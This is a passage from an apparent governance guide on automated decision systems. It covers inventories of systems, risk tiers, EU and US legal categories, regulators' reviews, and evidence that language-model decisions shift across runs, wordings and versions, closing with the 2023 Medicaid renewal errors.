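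The organisation can use a fallback only if its contract lets it leave or suspend the supplier's product. Useful exit terms include the right to suspend use without penalty, advance notice of model changes, and copies of all inputs and scores in a form that another system can read. The contract should also require the supplier to disclose which foundation model its product uses and to report serious faults that other customers have found, since no single customer can see them all. These terms are much easier to get before signing than during a failure. They should also continue to apply if the supplier is sold. For example, another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, while employers were using its models to screen applicants.

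Finally, an organisation can randomise decisions close to the threshold. A lender with a minimum score of 600 might find that applicants at 595 and 605 default at almost the same rate. It could accept half of those between 590 and 610 by lottery, refuse those below and accept those above. If three lenders share a score and each runs its own lottery, an applicant in this band has a one in eight chance of being refused by all three. With a fixed cut-off, all three would refuse everyone from 590 to 599. The lottery also lets the lender see whether some of the people it would otherwise refuse repay their loans. Hedden and Raghavan write that the failure to try uncertain candidates is perhaps the most compelling objection to shared models.

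Randomising does not help people whom a serious flaw has pushed far below the threshold, and some of them will be the worst affected. It also makes it harder to give refused borrowers specific reasons. Agencies cannot randomise decisions about legal entitlements, because a claimant who qualifies for a benefit is entitled to receive it.

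## Listing the systems, ranking them and assigning responsibility

An organisation needs an inventory of its decision systems that records each one's purpose, owner, supplier, status and underlying model. Without it, nobody can tell that ten systems run on the same model. The organisation also needs the inventory to sort its systems into risk tiers, based on the harm their errors could do. It cannot examine every system equally closely, so the tier sets how much scrutiny each one gets.

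Many organisations have no complete list of the AI systems they use. For *Beware the gap* (2024), ASIC, Australia's financial conduct regulator, asked 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms to list every use of AI that affected consumers. Some needed extra time to answer, and ASIC suspected that they had no inventory or kept several separate ones. One firm that required staff to enter every model in a central register discovered while preparing its answer that some were missing.

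### What each entry records

The organisation first has to decide what counts as an entry. Some firms gave ASIC one use per line and some larger firms put several on a line, so its total of 624 uses is approximate. A workable unit is one model, or one set of rules, applied to one decision. If a bank uses the same model to set credit limits and to choose which late payers to call first, it makes two entries, because an error would do different harm in each decision. Both entries carry the same model identifier, so staff can search for the model and find every decision that a flaw in it could affect.

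Here is an entry for an invented system in an invented European city:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to suspend housing benefit when a claimant's stated income differs from payroll records |
| Role of the system | Suspends the payment and sends the letter; a caseworker looks only if the claimant objects |
| People affected | About 8,000 suspensions a year |
| Decision rule | Suspend if the model's mismatch score is above 0.8 |
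| Owner | The head of the benefits service, by name |
| Supplier and model | Product, version and any foundation model underneath |
| Inputs | Claim form, payroll data |
| Where the result goes | Payments system, debt recovery system |
| Dates | First use, last change, last test, next review |
| Tier and legal category | Top tier; high-risk under EU law |
| Fallback | Keep paying until a caseworker has checked |

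The row showing where the result goes is easy to leave out. Without it, the city might correct a wrong suspension in the payments system while the debt recovery system keeps sending payment demands to the same person.

The inventory should include rules that don't use AI, as Earnest's settlement now requires the company to do with its knockout rules. A list limited to AI would have omitted the averaging rule behind Robodebt.

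### AI inside bought software

Suppliers often add AI to products that their customers already use. APRA found AI increasingly embedded in software, platforms and developer tools, and firms had trouble seeing which foundation models and training data these products used. In ASIC's review, outside companies had developed the models in 30% of uses, and four of the 23 firms had built none of their own. One firm could not identify the technique used in each of its models, and said suppliers were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature".

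A search through the list of purchased software will miss much of this, because the list may just say "payroll system, bought 2016". It works better to start from decisions. The inventory team takes a dozen recent refusals of each kind and asks the staff involved to name every score, screen and document they used. It then asks the supplier of each product:

- Does any part of the product score, rank, filter or summarise people's cases?
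- Which features have you switched on since we signed the contract?
- Whose model do they use, and which version?
- Will you tell us before you change it?

If the supplier gives no clear answer, the team records "unknown" and treats the product as containing AI until it learns otherwise.

Staff can also test the software by entering an invented case twice, rewording the free-text answers the second time but keeping the facts the same. If the result changes, the software is interpreting the text in some way and the supplier has to explain how. An unchanged result proves little, since many statistical models ignore free text and always return the same score for the same facts.

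One firm in ASIC's review applied the same rules to models it bought as to its own. It obtained proof from suppliers that the models had been independently validated, validated them itself before use, arranged to be told of any changes, and considered the risks from its suppliers' own suppliers.

### Unapproved use

Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, means staff using AI tools outside the organisation's approval process. For example, a caseworker might paste a claimant's medical letters into a public chatbot and ask whether they support the claim, which brings an untested system into a consequential decision. Relins and Birks (2026) write in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that in policing, officers' own initiative has driven the uptake of general-purpose AI as much as formal programmes have. APRA also found staff in financial firms using AI tools outside approved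 controls. In many cases the firms relied on a written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, and had no technical barrier.

An organisation can look for unapproved AI use in network and sign-in logs, expense claims for subscriptions and lists of browser add-ons. None of these will show a caseworker using AI on a private phone. A survey can find some of those cases, provided that staff are not punished for answering honestly.

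An organization can also compare two separate searches to estimate how many uses both missed, a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose the logs show 40 unapproved uses and the survey shows 30, with 20 appearing in both. The survey found half of the uses in the logs. If it also found half of all uses, there are 60 in total. The two searches together found 50, so about 10 remain hidden. The true number is probably higher, because people who conceal a tool from the survey are also more likely to keep it off the office network.

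Each newly discovered use gets an inventory entry and a provisional tier. Someone then decides whether to stop it, replace it with an approved tool or put it through release approval.

### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory should be updated when a team changes a threshold, a supplier replaces a model, an owner leaves or an unchanged system is applied to new people. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three US bank regulators issued jointly, warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and recommends further analysis before doing so. Retired systems should stay on the list, marked as such, because people may challenge old decisions.

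Entries also need updating when policy changes. One insurer in ASIC's review had begun to require teams to consider telling customers about AI, but had not applied this to a claims model already in use. If each entry states which version of the policy the system was last checked against, a manager can find all the systems last checked before a new requirement was added.

The organisation can check whether its list of systems is complete by drawing 60 recent refusals at random each quarter and tracing which systems contributed to each. If all those systems are on the list, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of its refusals involve an unlisted system. With a sample of 20, it could only be that confident that the share is below about 14%. The check won't find a chatbot that a caseworker used without leaving a record.

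### Ranking systems by the harm they could do

A simple ranking gives each system one to three points on each of four factors:

- **Severity:** 1 for inconvenience, 2 for losing an opportunity or a moderate sum, 3 for losing a home, main income, care or liberty.
- **Volume:** 1 for fewer than 1,000 decisions a year, 2 for up to 20,000, 3 for more.
- **Reversibility:** 1 if the organisation can fully undo an error within days, 2 if it can undo part of the harm, 3 if it usually cannot.
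- **Automation:** 1 if a person decides from the original file, 2 if a person relies on the system's output, 3 if the system acts before anyone looks.

Suppose the invented city has two systems besides the one that suspends housing benefit. One filters applications for city jobs and the other renews parking permits.

| System | Decisions a year | Severity | Volume | Reversibility | Automation | Points multiplied |
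|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit suspension | 8,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
| Job application filter | 12,000 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Parking permit renewal | 60,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The benefit system gets three points for reversibility because the city can pay the missing money later but cannot undo an eviction. The job filter gets three because someone else will have the job by the time anyone finds the mistake. A wrongly refused permit is easier to correct because the driver can have it the next day.

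Multiplying the points separates the systems more clearly than adding them, which would give 11, 10 and 8. It also resembles the harm formula, which multiplies its factors. But the points are much too coarse to measure harm. For example, the permit system makes 7.5 times as many decisions as the benefit system but gets only 1.5 times as many points for volume.

Multiplying the scores can also hide a rare but terrible error. Suppose a tool advises social workers on whether to remove a child from home. It handles 50 cases a year and a social worker reads every file, so it scores 3 × 1 × 3 × 1 = 9, the same as parking permits. The city therefore needs a minimum tier for systems whose errors would be severe. It could, for example, put any system with three points for severity in the top tier, whatever its total.

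Teams tend to underrate some of these factors. ASIC found that some firms had considered the risk to the business more carefully than the risk to customers. Several that used identity checks developed overseas had identified the risk of missing a fraudster, but not the risk that the software would fail more often for some groups of Australian customers if its training data did not represent them. Other firms took comfort from customers being able to contest a wrong result, but had not considered those who would give up, perhaps without knowing that AI was involved, and leave the error uncorrected.

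A system's level of automation should be rated by what staff actually do, and many employers in the ICO's review had misjudged this. The team that wants to launch a system has a reason to put it in a low tier, so someone with no stake in the launch should confirm the tier.

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) sorts systems by two other factors: whether the system keeps learning after release, and how widely its errors can spread. The first affects how often to test, because a system that keeps learning can stop matching its test results without anyone changing it. The second calls for an addition to the points. A tool that matches names to addresses belongs in the same tier as the benefit suspensions if its output feeds them, even though it may seem harmless.

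One firm in ASIC's review had ten uses of AI and had given none of them a risk rating. One was a model that predicted which borrowers would default. About ten months after the model's launch, an internal report called it a "black box" and said staff could not explain how its variables affected an applicant's score. The firm kept using it for several more months before switching to a simpler model.

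### When many small uses add up

Relins and Birks object to reserving scrutiny for high-stakes uses. They argue that the stakes depend on where a tool's output ends up, which the organisation may not know when it ranks the tool. A summary of an incident report looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may later rely on it to decide whether a child needs protection. They also argue that many low-stakes uses together can have more effect than any single high-stakes one. If every officer uses AI tools to draft reports and summarise evidence, the tools gradually shape what the whole force knows, and auditors would struggle to trace the effect.

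Their paper makes an argument and does not measure this combined effect, but it could be large. Suppose the city's caseworkers use AI to summarise 400,000 documents a year. The tool leaves out an important fact in 1% of them, and 5% of those omissions lead to a wrong decision. That makes 200 wrong decisions a year. If 2% of the 8,000 benefit suspensions are wrong, the system in the top tier produces 160. Many ranking schemes would put the summarising tool at the bottom because it doesn't make decisions itself.

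An organisation can allow for this by also ranking groups of systems. It assesses together all the tools that contribute to one kind of decision, such as granting home care, and gives the group its own tier. It does the same for all the tools that run on one model. The Federal Reserve's guidance also recommends assessing risk in aggregate, including the risk from models that rely on common data, assumptions or methods. The organisation can also set a volume limit, so that when a bottom-tier tool passes, say, 50,000 uses a year, someone has to measure how it affects decisions.

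To measure the effect of the AI summaries, the organisation can give the same 500 past cases to two groups of caseworkers, one with the summaries and one with the original documents. It also needs to know how often two caseworkers disagree when both have the originals. If they disagree on 8% of cases when both have the originals and 11% when one has only the summary, the summaries probably add about three percentage points of disagreement, although a sample of 500 leaves a wide margin of error.

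Relins and Birks doubt that anyone can measure the accuracy of general-purpose AI in the usual way, because no agreed standard defines a correct summary. Comparing the groups' decisions partly avoids this problem, since nobody has to judge the summaries. But the result holds only for that task and model version, and it doesn't show which group decided correctly.

They also suggest treating all of policing as high-stakes, which would end disputes over where to draw the line. But a police force with 200 AI uses in its top tier would still need to rank them to decide which to examine first. It would be more practical to presume that a tool belongs in the top tier if its output can be used in a decision about someone's liberty, and to let its owner argue for a lower tier.

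Their advice on labelling is easier to adopt. They recommend classing a system as general-purpose AI if a general-purpose model performs any step in it, however specialised the product looks. A credit-scoring system that calculates scores with an ordinary statistical model would count as general-purpose AI if a language model extracted the applicant's income from scanned payslips.

### Legal categories in December 2026

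Laws and official guidance sort AI uses too, but their categories leave out some systems that an organisation should put in its top tier.

#### The European Union

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the four levels of risk in the EU's AI Act: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. Systems with unacceptable risk are banned. The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces took effect in February 2025, so before ranking a tool that recognises employees' emotions, an employer should check whether it has to switch the tool off.

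A system can be high-risk by two routes. One covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The other, which matters more for consequential decisions, is the list of purposes in the European Union's *Annex III*. The list includes AI for:

- filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding on promotion or dismissal;
- assessing whether people are creditworthy, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud;
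- assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance;
- deciding whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, or reducing, stopping or reclaiming them;
- deciding admission to schools and universities;
- prioritising emergency calls and emergency patients.

The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. The list therefore includes a tool that sets a patient's private health insurance premium, but it is unclear whether it includes one that the insurer uses to refuse to pay for that patient's operation. Car and home insurance are not on the list.

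According to the *high risk ai systems* page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, a listed system may fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not significantly affect the outcome of a decision. It must also meet one of the conditions in Article 6(3) of the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) warns that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, this exception could be narrower than many suppliers expect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

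The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

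Systems already in use when the requirements start will come under them only if their design later changes significantly, except that public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that installs a hiring filter in November 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore avoid requirements that would apply to the same filter installed a month later. This makes the dates in the inventory legally important and gives companies a reason to put off redesigns, including some that would reduce errors.

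#### The United States

Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, a US federal agency's use of AI is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test high-impact uses before deployment, complete an impact assessment, continue monitoring and give people a way to appeal, among other requirements. The memorandum doesn't apply to private companies.

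State laws use other tests. Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start to 30 June 2026, while lawmakers continued to debate its content. Organisations that built their categories around the 2024 text should compare them with the statute now in force. California's 2025 privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. A score that a manager weighs alongside other evidence could meet Colorado's original test but not California's. An inventory should therefore describe what each system does in the decision rather than just labelling it high-risk.

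SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve guidance mentioned above, mainly concerns US banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It came out on 17 April 2026 and replaced SR 11-7, which had been the standard reference since 2011. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

Under SR 26-2, each bank ranks its own models instead of using a list of high-risk purposes. It ranks them by materiality, which combines a model's purpose with its exposure (how much the bank's business decisions depend on it). The bank then considers how error-prone the model is likely to be, given its complexity, assumptions and data. This method is sensible for protecting the bank, but the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A model for small emergency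 loans might have very little effect on a large bank's accounts but matter a great deal to applicants who are refused. A bank that uses this ranking for consequential decisions also has to account for how severely the customer could be affected.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls for these under their general risk management. The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card would probably not have counted as a model.

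The table applies three of these categories to five systems.

| System | EU high-risk list | US federal "high-impact" | SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI filter for job applications | Listed | Only at a federal agency, if a principal basis for the decision | Outside its main focus |
| Bank's statistical credit score | Listed | No | Covered |
| Language model that reads payslips for a bank's credit score | Depends on its effect on the decision | No | Left out |
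| Private health insurer's AI for refusing claims | Not clearly listed | No | No |
| Lender's fixed rule without AI | No | No | Left out |

The fixed rule falls outside all three, even if it refuses more people than the other four systems together. An organisation that copies its tiers from the law will therefore overlook some of its most harmful systems. Ranking by harm first and recording the legal category separately is safer.

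### Central, local and mixed responsibility

Every system needs one named person who answers for its results and has the authority to switch it off. Organisations differ in how much they leave to that person.

Under local control, each department chooses, tests and monitors its own systems. The head of benefits knows what wrongly suspending payments does to a family and can change the procedure the same day. But departments rarely see each other's systems, so three of them may buy products that run on the same foundation model without anyone noticing. They may also define their risk tiers differently.

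Under central control, one unit keeps the inventory, sets the tiers and decides what goes into use. It can find shared models and apply one standard. But its staff do not handle cases, so they may miss problems that caseworkers could describe. Departments also have to wait for the unit's decisions.

A mixed arrangement divides the work. In the invented city, it might look like this:

| Task | Who is responsible |
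|---|---|
| Format of the inventory, tiers and shared test criteria | Central unit |
| Results of the benefit system, daily monitoring, first response to errors | Head of benefits |
| Testing before launch | Specialists who did not build or buy the system |
| Checking that the others did their work | Internal audit |
| Suspending a shared model in all departments | Central unit |

Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank that divides the work in a similar way for a model that raises credit limits. The analytics team documents the model's data, thresholds and bias tests. A separate model-risk unit reviews the documentation with experts in credit and regulation. Before the model goes live, internal audit confirms that these steps took place.

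Reviewers need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. SR 26-2 calls critical review by such people "effective challenge". A junior analyst who reports to the manager launching the system may have only the expertise.

Dividing responsibility can leave gaps between teams. At a global bank that Lanzolla and colleagues studied, AI flagged possible fraud, and the main problems came from how the alerts were then handled. Some went to the wrong team or to two teams at once, and others stayed open because it was unclear who was responsible for the next step. Customer service sometimes contacted people about alerts that the fraud team had not yet confirmed. The bank mapped the process and made one team responsible for each decision point. It also let analysts close weak alerts themselves and brought in customer service only after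 the fraud review. The article reports fewer delays and misdirected alerts but gives no figures.

Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that risk, technical and business teams often monitor the same system separately, so nobody has all the evidence needed to judge it. In the city, for example, the technical team might see that the benefit system is running normally, while the finance team sees that it is saving money and the appeals team sees that complaints have doubled. Someone who sees all three reports would suspect that the savings come from wrongful suspensions, so the named owner should receive all three.

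The mixed arrangement best suits an organisation with several departments and some shared models. Someone has to look across departments to find flaws in the shared models, and people who know the cases have to recognise how those flaws affect people. An organisation with five systems can probably give the central tasks to one person.

### What the supervisory reviews found

ASIC's review is the most detailed of three recent ones by financial regulators. It covered 23 firms, which reported the AI they were using or developing in December 2023, answered questions about how they managed it and handed over their policies. ASIC met 12 of them in June 2024. ASIC chose firms it thought likely to use AI, so the results do not represent the whole industry.

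It sorted the firms' governance into three broad types. The least mature firms, which it called "latent", had not considered the specific risks of AI and relied entirely on existing procedures. Decentralised firms, in the middle, adapted existing procedures and left much to individual business units. They often had someone responsible for each model but not always a senior executive responsible overall. The most mature firms had a central strategy, an AI committee or council, board reporting, and policies covering a system from design to retirement.

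The regulator then compared maturity with use:

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Limited use of AI | 9 firms | 4 firms |
| Significant use of AI | 2 firms | 8 firms |

It considered the most dangerous firms to be the two with significant AI use and weak governance. Both were fairly small, and neither used generative AI. Fourteen of the 23 firms planned to use more AI. Thirteen of these were improving their governance or planning to, but only one appeared to have improved it before expanding its use of AI.

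The policies had large gaps. Only 12 firms had AI policies or guidance that mentioned fairness or related ideas such as bias, and only 10 had any that covered telling customers about AI. None appeared to have set up a specific way to contest a result that involved AI. Some of the policies that mentioned fairness only stated a principle, and the regulator could not tell how staff applied it.

These figures are now three years old. At the time, generative AI made up 5% of the uses in operation and 22% of those in development. Firms' policies have probably changed since then.

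Most of the firms APRA examined in late 2025 recognised that existing rules applied to AI, but few had working procedures for applying them. APRA found weak controls over monitoring, changing and retiring AI systems, and many internal audit teams lacked the skills to examine AI. Boards were enthusiastic about the benefits but relied too much on suppliers' presentations. APRA now expects firms to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, and to assign responsibility for each stage of a system's life. Its letter gives no counts, including the number of firms examined, and the two Australian regulators asked different questions, so their reviews cannot show whether governance improved between them.

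In Britain, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The regulator drew them from its supervision, discussions with the industry and programmes in which firms try out AI with its support. Examples chosen this way can show firms what the regulator wants, but not how common each practice is.

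### Whether better governance reduces harm

None of these reviews shows that a particular governance structure leads to fewer wrong decisions. ASIC did not test outcomes for consumers. It also counted a central strategy and central accountability as signs of maturity, so its finding that the most mature firms were centralised cannot be evidence that centralisation works better. Lanzolla and colleagues offer case examples with no comparison group, and Srivastava and Sah offer an argument. SR 26-2 states that validation quality depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management.

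There are still good reasons to keep an inventory and name an owner. An organisation cannot switch off a faulty model everywhere if it doesn't know where the model is. The benefit of a new committee or a central AI office is much less certain.

A large organisation could use a reorganisation to test whether central control reduces wrong refusals. Suppose it has ten departments and plans to move them all to central control. It picks five by lottery to move in January and leaves the others until the following January. Before the first move and again in December, staff in each department recheck a random sample of 300 of its refusals. If wrong refusals fall from 4% to 2% in the first five departments and stay at 4% in the rest, central control has probably helped. In a single department, the same fall would be from 12 wrong refusals to 6, which could easily be chance.

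## Keeping decision rules consistent across systems

An inventory shows which systems apply the same policy, but not whether they apply it the same way. Systems can differ in how they apply it even when every team is careful.

### How one policy becomes several rules

Suppose a European city council decides to help households "with an income below €1,600 a month", and five departments build this rule into five systems. A cleaner who lives with her young daughter applies to all five. She took home €1,520 in each of two months and €1,640 in the latest month, when she worked overtime, for an average of €1,560. Her pay before tax averaged €1,950, and she also gets €250 a month in child benefit.

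| System | What it counts as income | Her income | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit | Average take-home pay over three months | €1,560 | €1,600 | Accepted |
| School meals | Average pay before tax | €1,950 | €1,600 | Refused |
| Transport pass | Average take-home pay over three months | €1,560 | €1,550 | Refused |
| Childcare | Average take-home pay plus child benefit | €1,810 | €1,600 | Refused |
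| Heating grant | Take-home pay on the latest payslip | €1,640 | €1,600 | Refused |

The council's sentence does not define income, so the housing team took it to mean money the family can spend, and the school meals team took it to mean salary. Each team wrote its reading into a specification, and the developers coded exactly what they received. In January the council raised the limit from €1,550 to €1,600, but the transport team won't update its software until June. The childcare department bought a product that counts child benefit as income by default, and nobody changed the setting. The heating team uses a language model instructed to check whether the applicant's "current income" is below the limit, and the model relies on the latest payslip.

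Policies leave some thresholds unspecified. If a council tells departments to investigate "suspicious" claims, one team may investigate everyone with a fraud score above 0.7 and another only those above 0.8. Each team's system could still pass a test against its own specification.

The number of pairs of systems that can conflict grows much faster than the number of systems. Five systems make 10 pairs, and 50 make 1,225. Comparing that many pairs by hand is impractical, but checking 50 systems against one agreed set of answers takes only 50 comparisons.

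Even when each system is accurate, many people can get a wrong answer from at least one of them. If five systems each apply a policy correctly in 98% of cases, and their errors are independent, about 10% of people assessed by all five will get at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.98⁵). With 20 systems, about 33% will. If the errors tend to fall on the same people, fewer people will be affected, but each will get more wrong answers on average.

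### How much people disagree

People who apply the same policy also reach different answers. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) describes a customer of a global financial firm who accidentally sent one application to two offices. The offices had the same guidelines but returned very different quotes.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used "noise" to mean variability that an organisation doesn't want. He, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend measuring it with a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same cases separately and the organisation compares their answers. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an audit at an insurance company, where the median difference was 55% between two underwriters' prices for the same policy and 43% between two claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim. Each difference is the gap between two figures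 divided by their average, so quotes of $800 and $1,400 differ by about 55%. The three also asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, and the median answer was 10%.

These figures come from one insurer and concern amounts of money, so they are weak evidence of how often two people would disagree on a yes-or-no decision. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) found a different kind of inconsistency in disability benefit decisions. Human experts rated how well people functioned and decided whether to grant them benefits, but their ratings had no statistically significant relationship to their decisions. The same was true of the language models tested.

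AI has more to offer when people disagree about what words mean. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), people disagree with each other about the meaning of legal terms much more than language models do. However, the models could still share errors.

### Whether language models give the same answer twice

Software with fixed rules gives the same output whenever it receives the same facts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second run on the same facts can give a different output.

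Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had four models score 572 CVs seven times each. For each job, they took the five candidates with the best average scores and counted how many were missing from the top five in a given run. On average, 18% were missing with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because of ties at the cut-off. The other two were "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. They were much steadier, at 3% for Jev and 0% for Laya.

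Small changes in score can alter a shortlist, because a fraction of a point can move a candidate from fifth place to sixth. When researchers measured only whether a model labelled a CV a fit, Sol departed from its usual answer 1.7% of the time and Luna 5.6%. An organisation that ranks people can therefore expect less stable results than one that checks each person against a fixed standard.

Laya's results were perfectly repeatable, but small additions to a CV could change them. When the researchers added a name or a line about the candidate's background to CVs in Laya's top five, 12% to 24% of those candidates fell out of the top five, depending on what was added. For Jev, the highest figure was 8%.

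Some developers try to make a model's answers repeatable by setting its "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) tested this on financial tasks. Two small models gave identical answers every time, but the larger GPT-OSS-120B did not.

#### Different wordings

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested whether the writing style of a complaint affects the remedy AI systems choose. The study used real complaints made to a US consumer finance regulator. Language models rewrote each one in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of comparisons, depending on the system.

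These percentages look small because most complaints got no money in any style. Across all 36 styles, 10% to 23% of complaints had at least one version that got a different decision about money from the rest. Some rewrites had changed a fact by mistake, but the disagreement hardly fell when Priest excluded those flagged by two other language models. The systems also responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in relevant facts as to style, so their decisions were far from random.

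One remedy is to rewrite every complaint in a standard style before the system decides. This narrowed one model's gaps between education and income groups, but Priest found no clear improvement in the stability of individual decisions. The model may also react to the wording of the standard rewrite. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles reduced GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money only from 4.1% to 3.6%.

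Older and smaller models did much worse with CVs. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote CVs for invented candidates in several formats without changing their qualifications. Changing the format altered which of two candidates scored higher, or whether they tied, in 28% to 46% of comparisons. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified, so a tiny change in score could alter the result. Only 4% to 5% of answers changed with two simple keyword-matching methods, but these methods gave the stronger candidate a higher score less than half the time.

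*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) found that, in loan approval, the decisions of two Gemma models depended mostly on the applicant's profile, while other models were more affected by superficial differences in the wording of the instructions.

The order in which a model reads the files also affects its decisions. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, showed four models two CVs at a time. All four picked the stronger candidate more often when that CV came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, but found a preference for whoever came first. Scoring each person separately avoids this order effect.

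#### Different models and versions

Two departments can use the same score threshold but apply different rules if they use different models. Roy and colleagues asked each of four models to score CVs from 0 to 100 and, separately, to say "shortlist" or "reject". The threshold that best matched the model's own shortlisting was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two. A threshold of 65 would therefore be strict with one product and lenient with another. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three models gave differing final judgments on 39% of CVs.

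New versions of the same model can change results even more. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) used language models to review research papers. The share of papers accepted fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini. Repeating the review with the same version changed the verdict on no more than five papers.

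An organisation cannot assume that a new model version will be stricter than the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay marking and found that severity shifted in no consistent direction, even within one company's models. Adjusting the new scores so that their average matches the old one also helps little. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) found that after one update to a Mistral model, 59% of the research proposals in the top 30% were different. The model gave 93% of proposals the same score, so very small changes decided which ones were selected. Adjusting the average repaired almost none of these individual differences.

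Deciding on benefits differs from marking essays or reviewing papers, but it calls for a similar precaution. The organisation should keep using the same model version where the supplier allows it, and treat a new version as a new rule until tests show that it decides cases the same way.

Ul Haq and colleagues, Priest, and Chen and Xiao did not give their files to human staff, so their results cannot show whether the models are more consistent than the people they might replace. An organisation can test this with a noise audit. It gives 50 files to several caseworkers and runs the same files through the model several times, then compares how often the answers differ within each group and how often they are wrong.

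### The 2023 Medicaid renewals

The same misreading of a rule can end up in dozens of systems run by separate organisations. US states run Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, under federal rules, and normally check once a year whether each person still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled. From April 2023, states could remove people again.

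A state must try to renew each household member's coverage separately, using data it already holds, before asking anyone for paperwork. Children can qualify when the adults they live with do not. Suppose the monthly income limit is $2,500 for a mother and $4,000 for her son, and the family earns $3,000. The state should renew the son's coverage automatically and request paperwork only for the mother.

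Many states' software checked the household as a whole. *Individual/household determinations*, guidance from USDS, a federal technology team, describes how the code did this. In some systems, a flag on one person stopped automatic renewal for everyone in the case. Others applied the adult income limit to the children. In the example, the son would have lost his insurance if his mother hadn't returned a form that the state didn't need to send him.

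In August 2023 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, ordered every state to check its system. *29 States, D.C. Violate Medicaid Renewal Requirements* (Kozminski, 2023) reported the first count that September, which was 29 states and Washington, D.C., with almost 500,000 people affected. GAO (2024), Congress's audit office, later reported 29 states and about 420,000 people. One of the 29 had corrected the fault before anybody lost coverage. CMS told the auditors that everyone affected had their coverage back by January 2024.

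The software may have been doing what officials had asked for. Illinois officials told GAO that they had not understood the federal guidance to require checking each individual, so the state had programmed its systems to check households. Other states mistakenly believed that they already complied. Self-reporting is therefore a weak control, because a state that has misread a rule will honestly report that it follows it. According to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action* (2023), Florida and Texas attested that they checked individuals, while Georgia said it did not.

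Kate McEvoy, who led the association of state Medicaid directors, wrote that the issue "has not emerged previously" (McEvoy, in *NAMD responds to ex parte issue*). But the requirement was old, and CMS officials told GAO that most of the compliance problems they found in early 2023 predated the pandemic. Nobody would have found the fault from the total numbers, because the 420,000 were less than 2% of the 27 million people states removed after the checks resumed (GAO, *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance*, 2025). USDS spotted the fault while helping several states with their systems.

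CMS could have found the error years earlier with a single test case, by sending every state the same invented family, with a mother over the income limit and a child under it, and asking how its system handled the case. CMS now requires all states to assess their compliance with the federal renewal rules and demonstrate it by 31 December 2026.

### One owner, one source and shared test cases

Every rule that several systems use needs an owner, in addition to the owner of each system. In the city, the head of finance could own the definition of household income. When a caseworker asks whether overtime counts, the head of finance decides for all five departments and writes down the answer. She might define household income as the average take-home pay of everyone in the household over the last three months, excluding child benefit. She also has to define a household, for example as people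 who share living costs.

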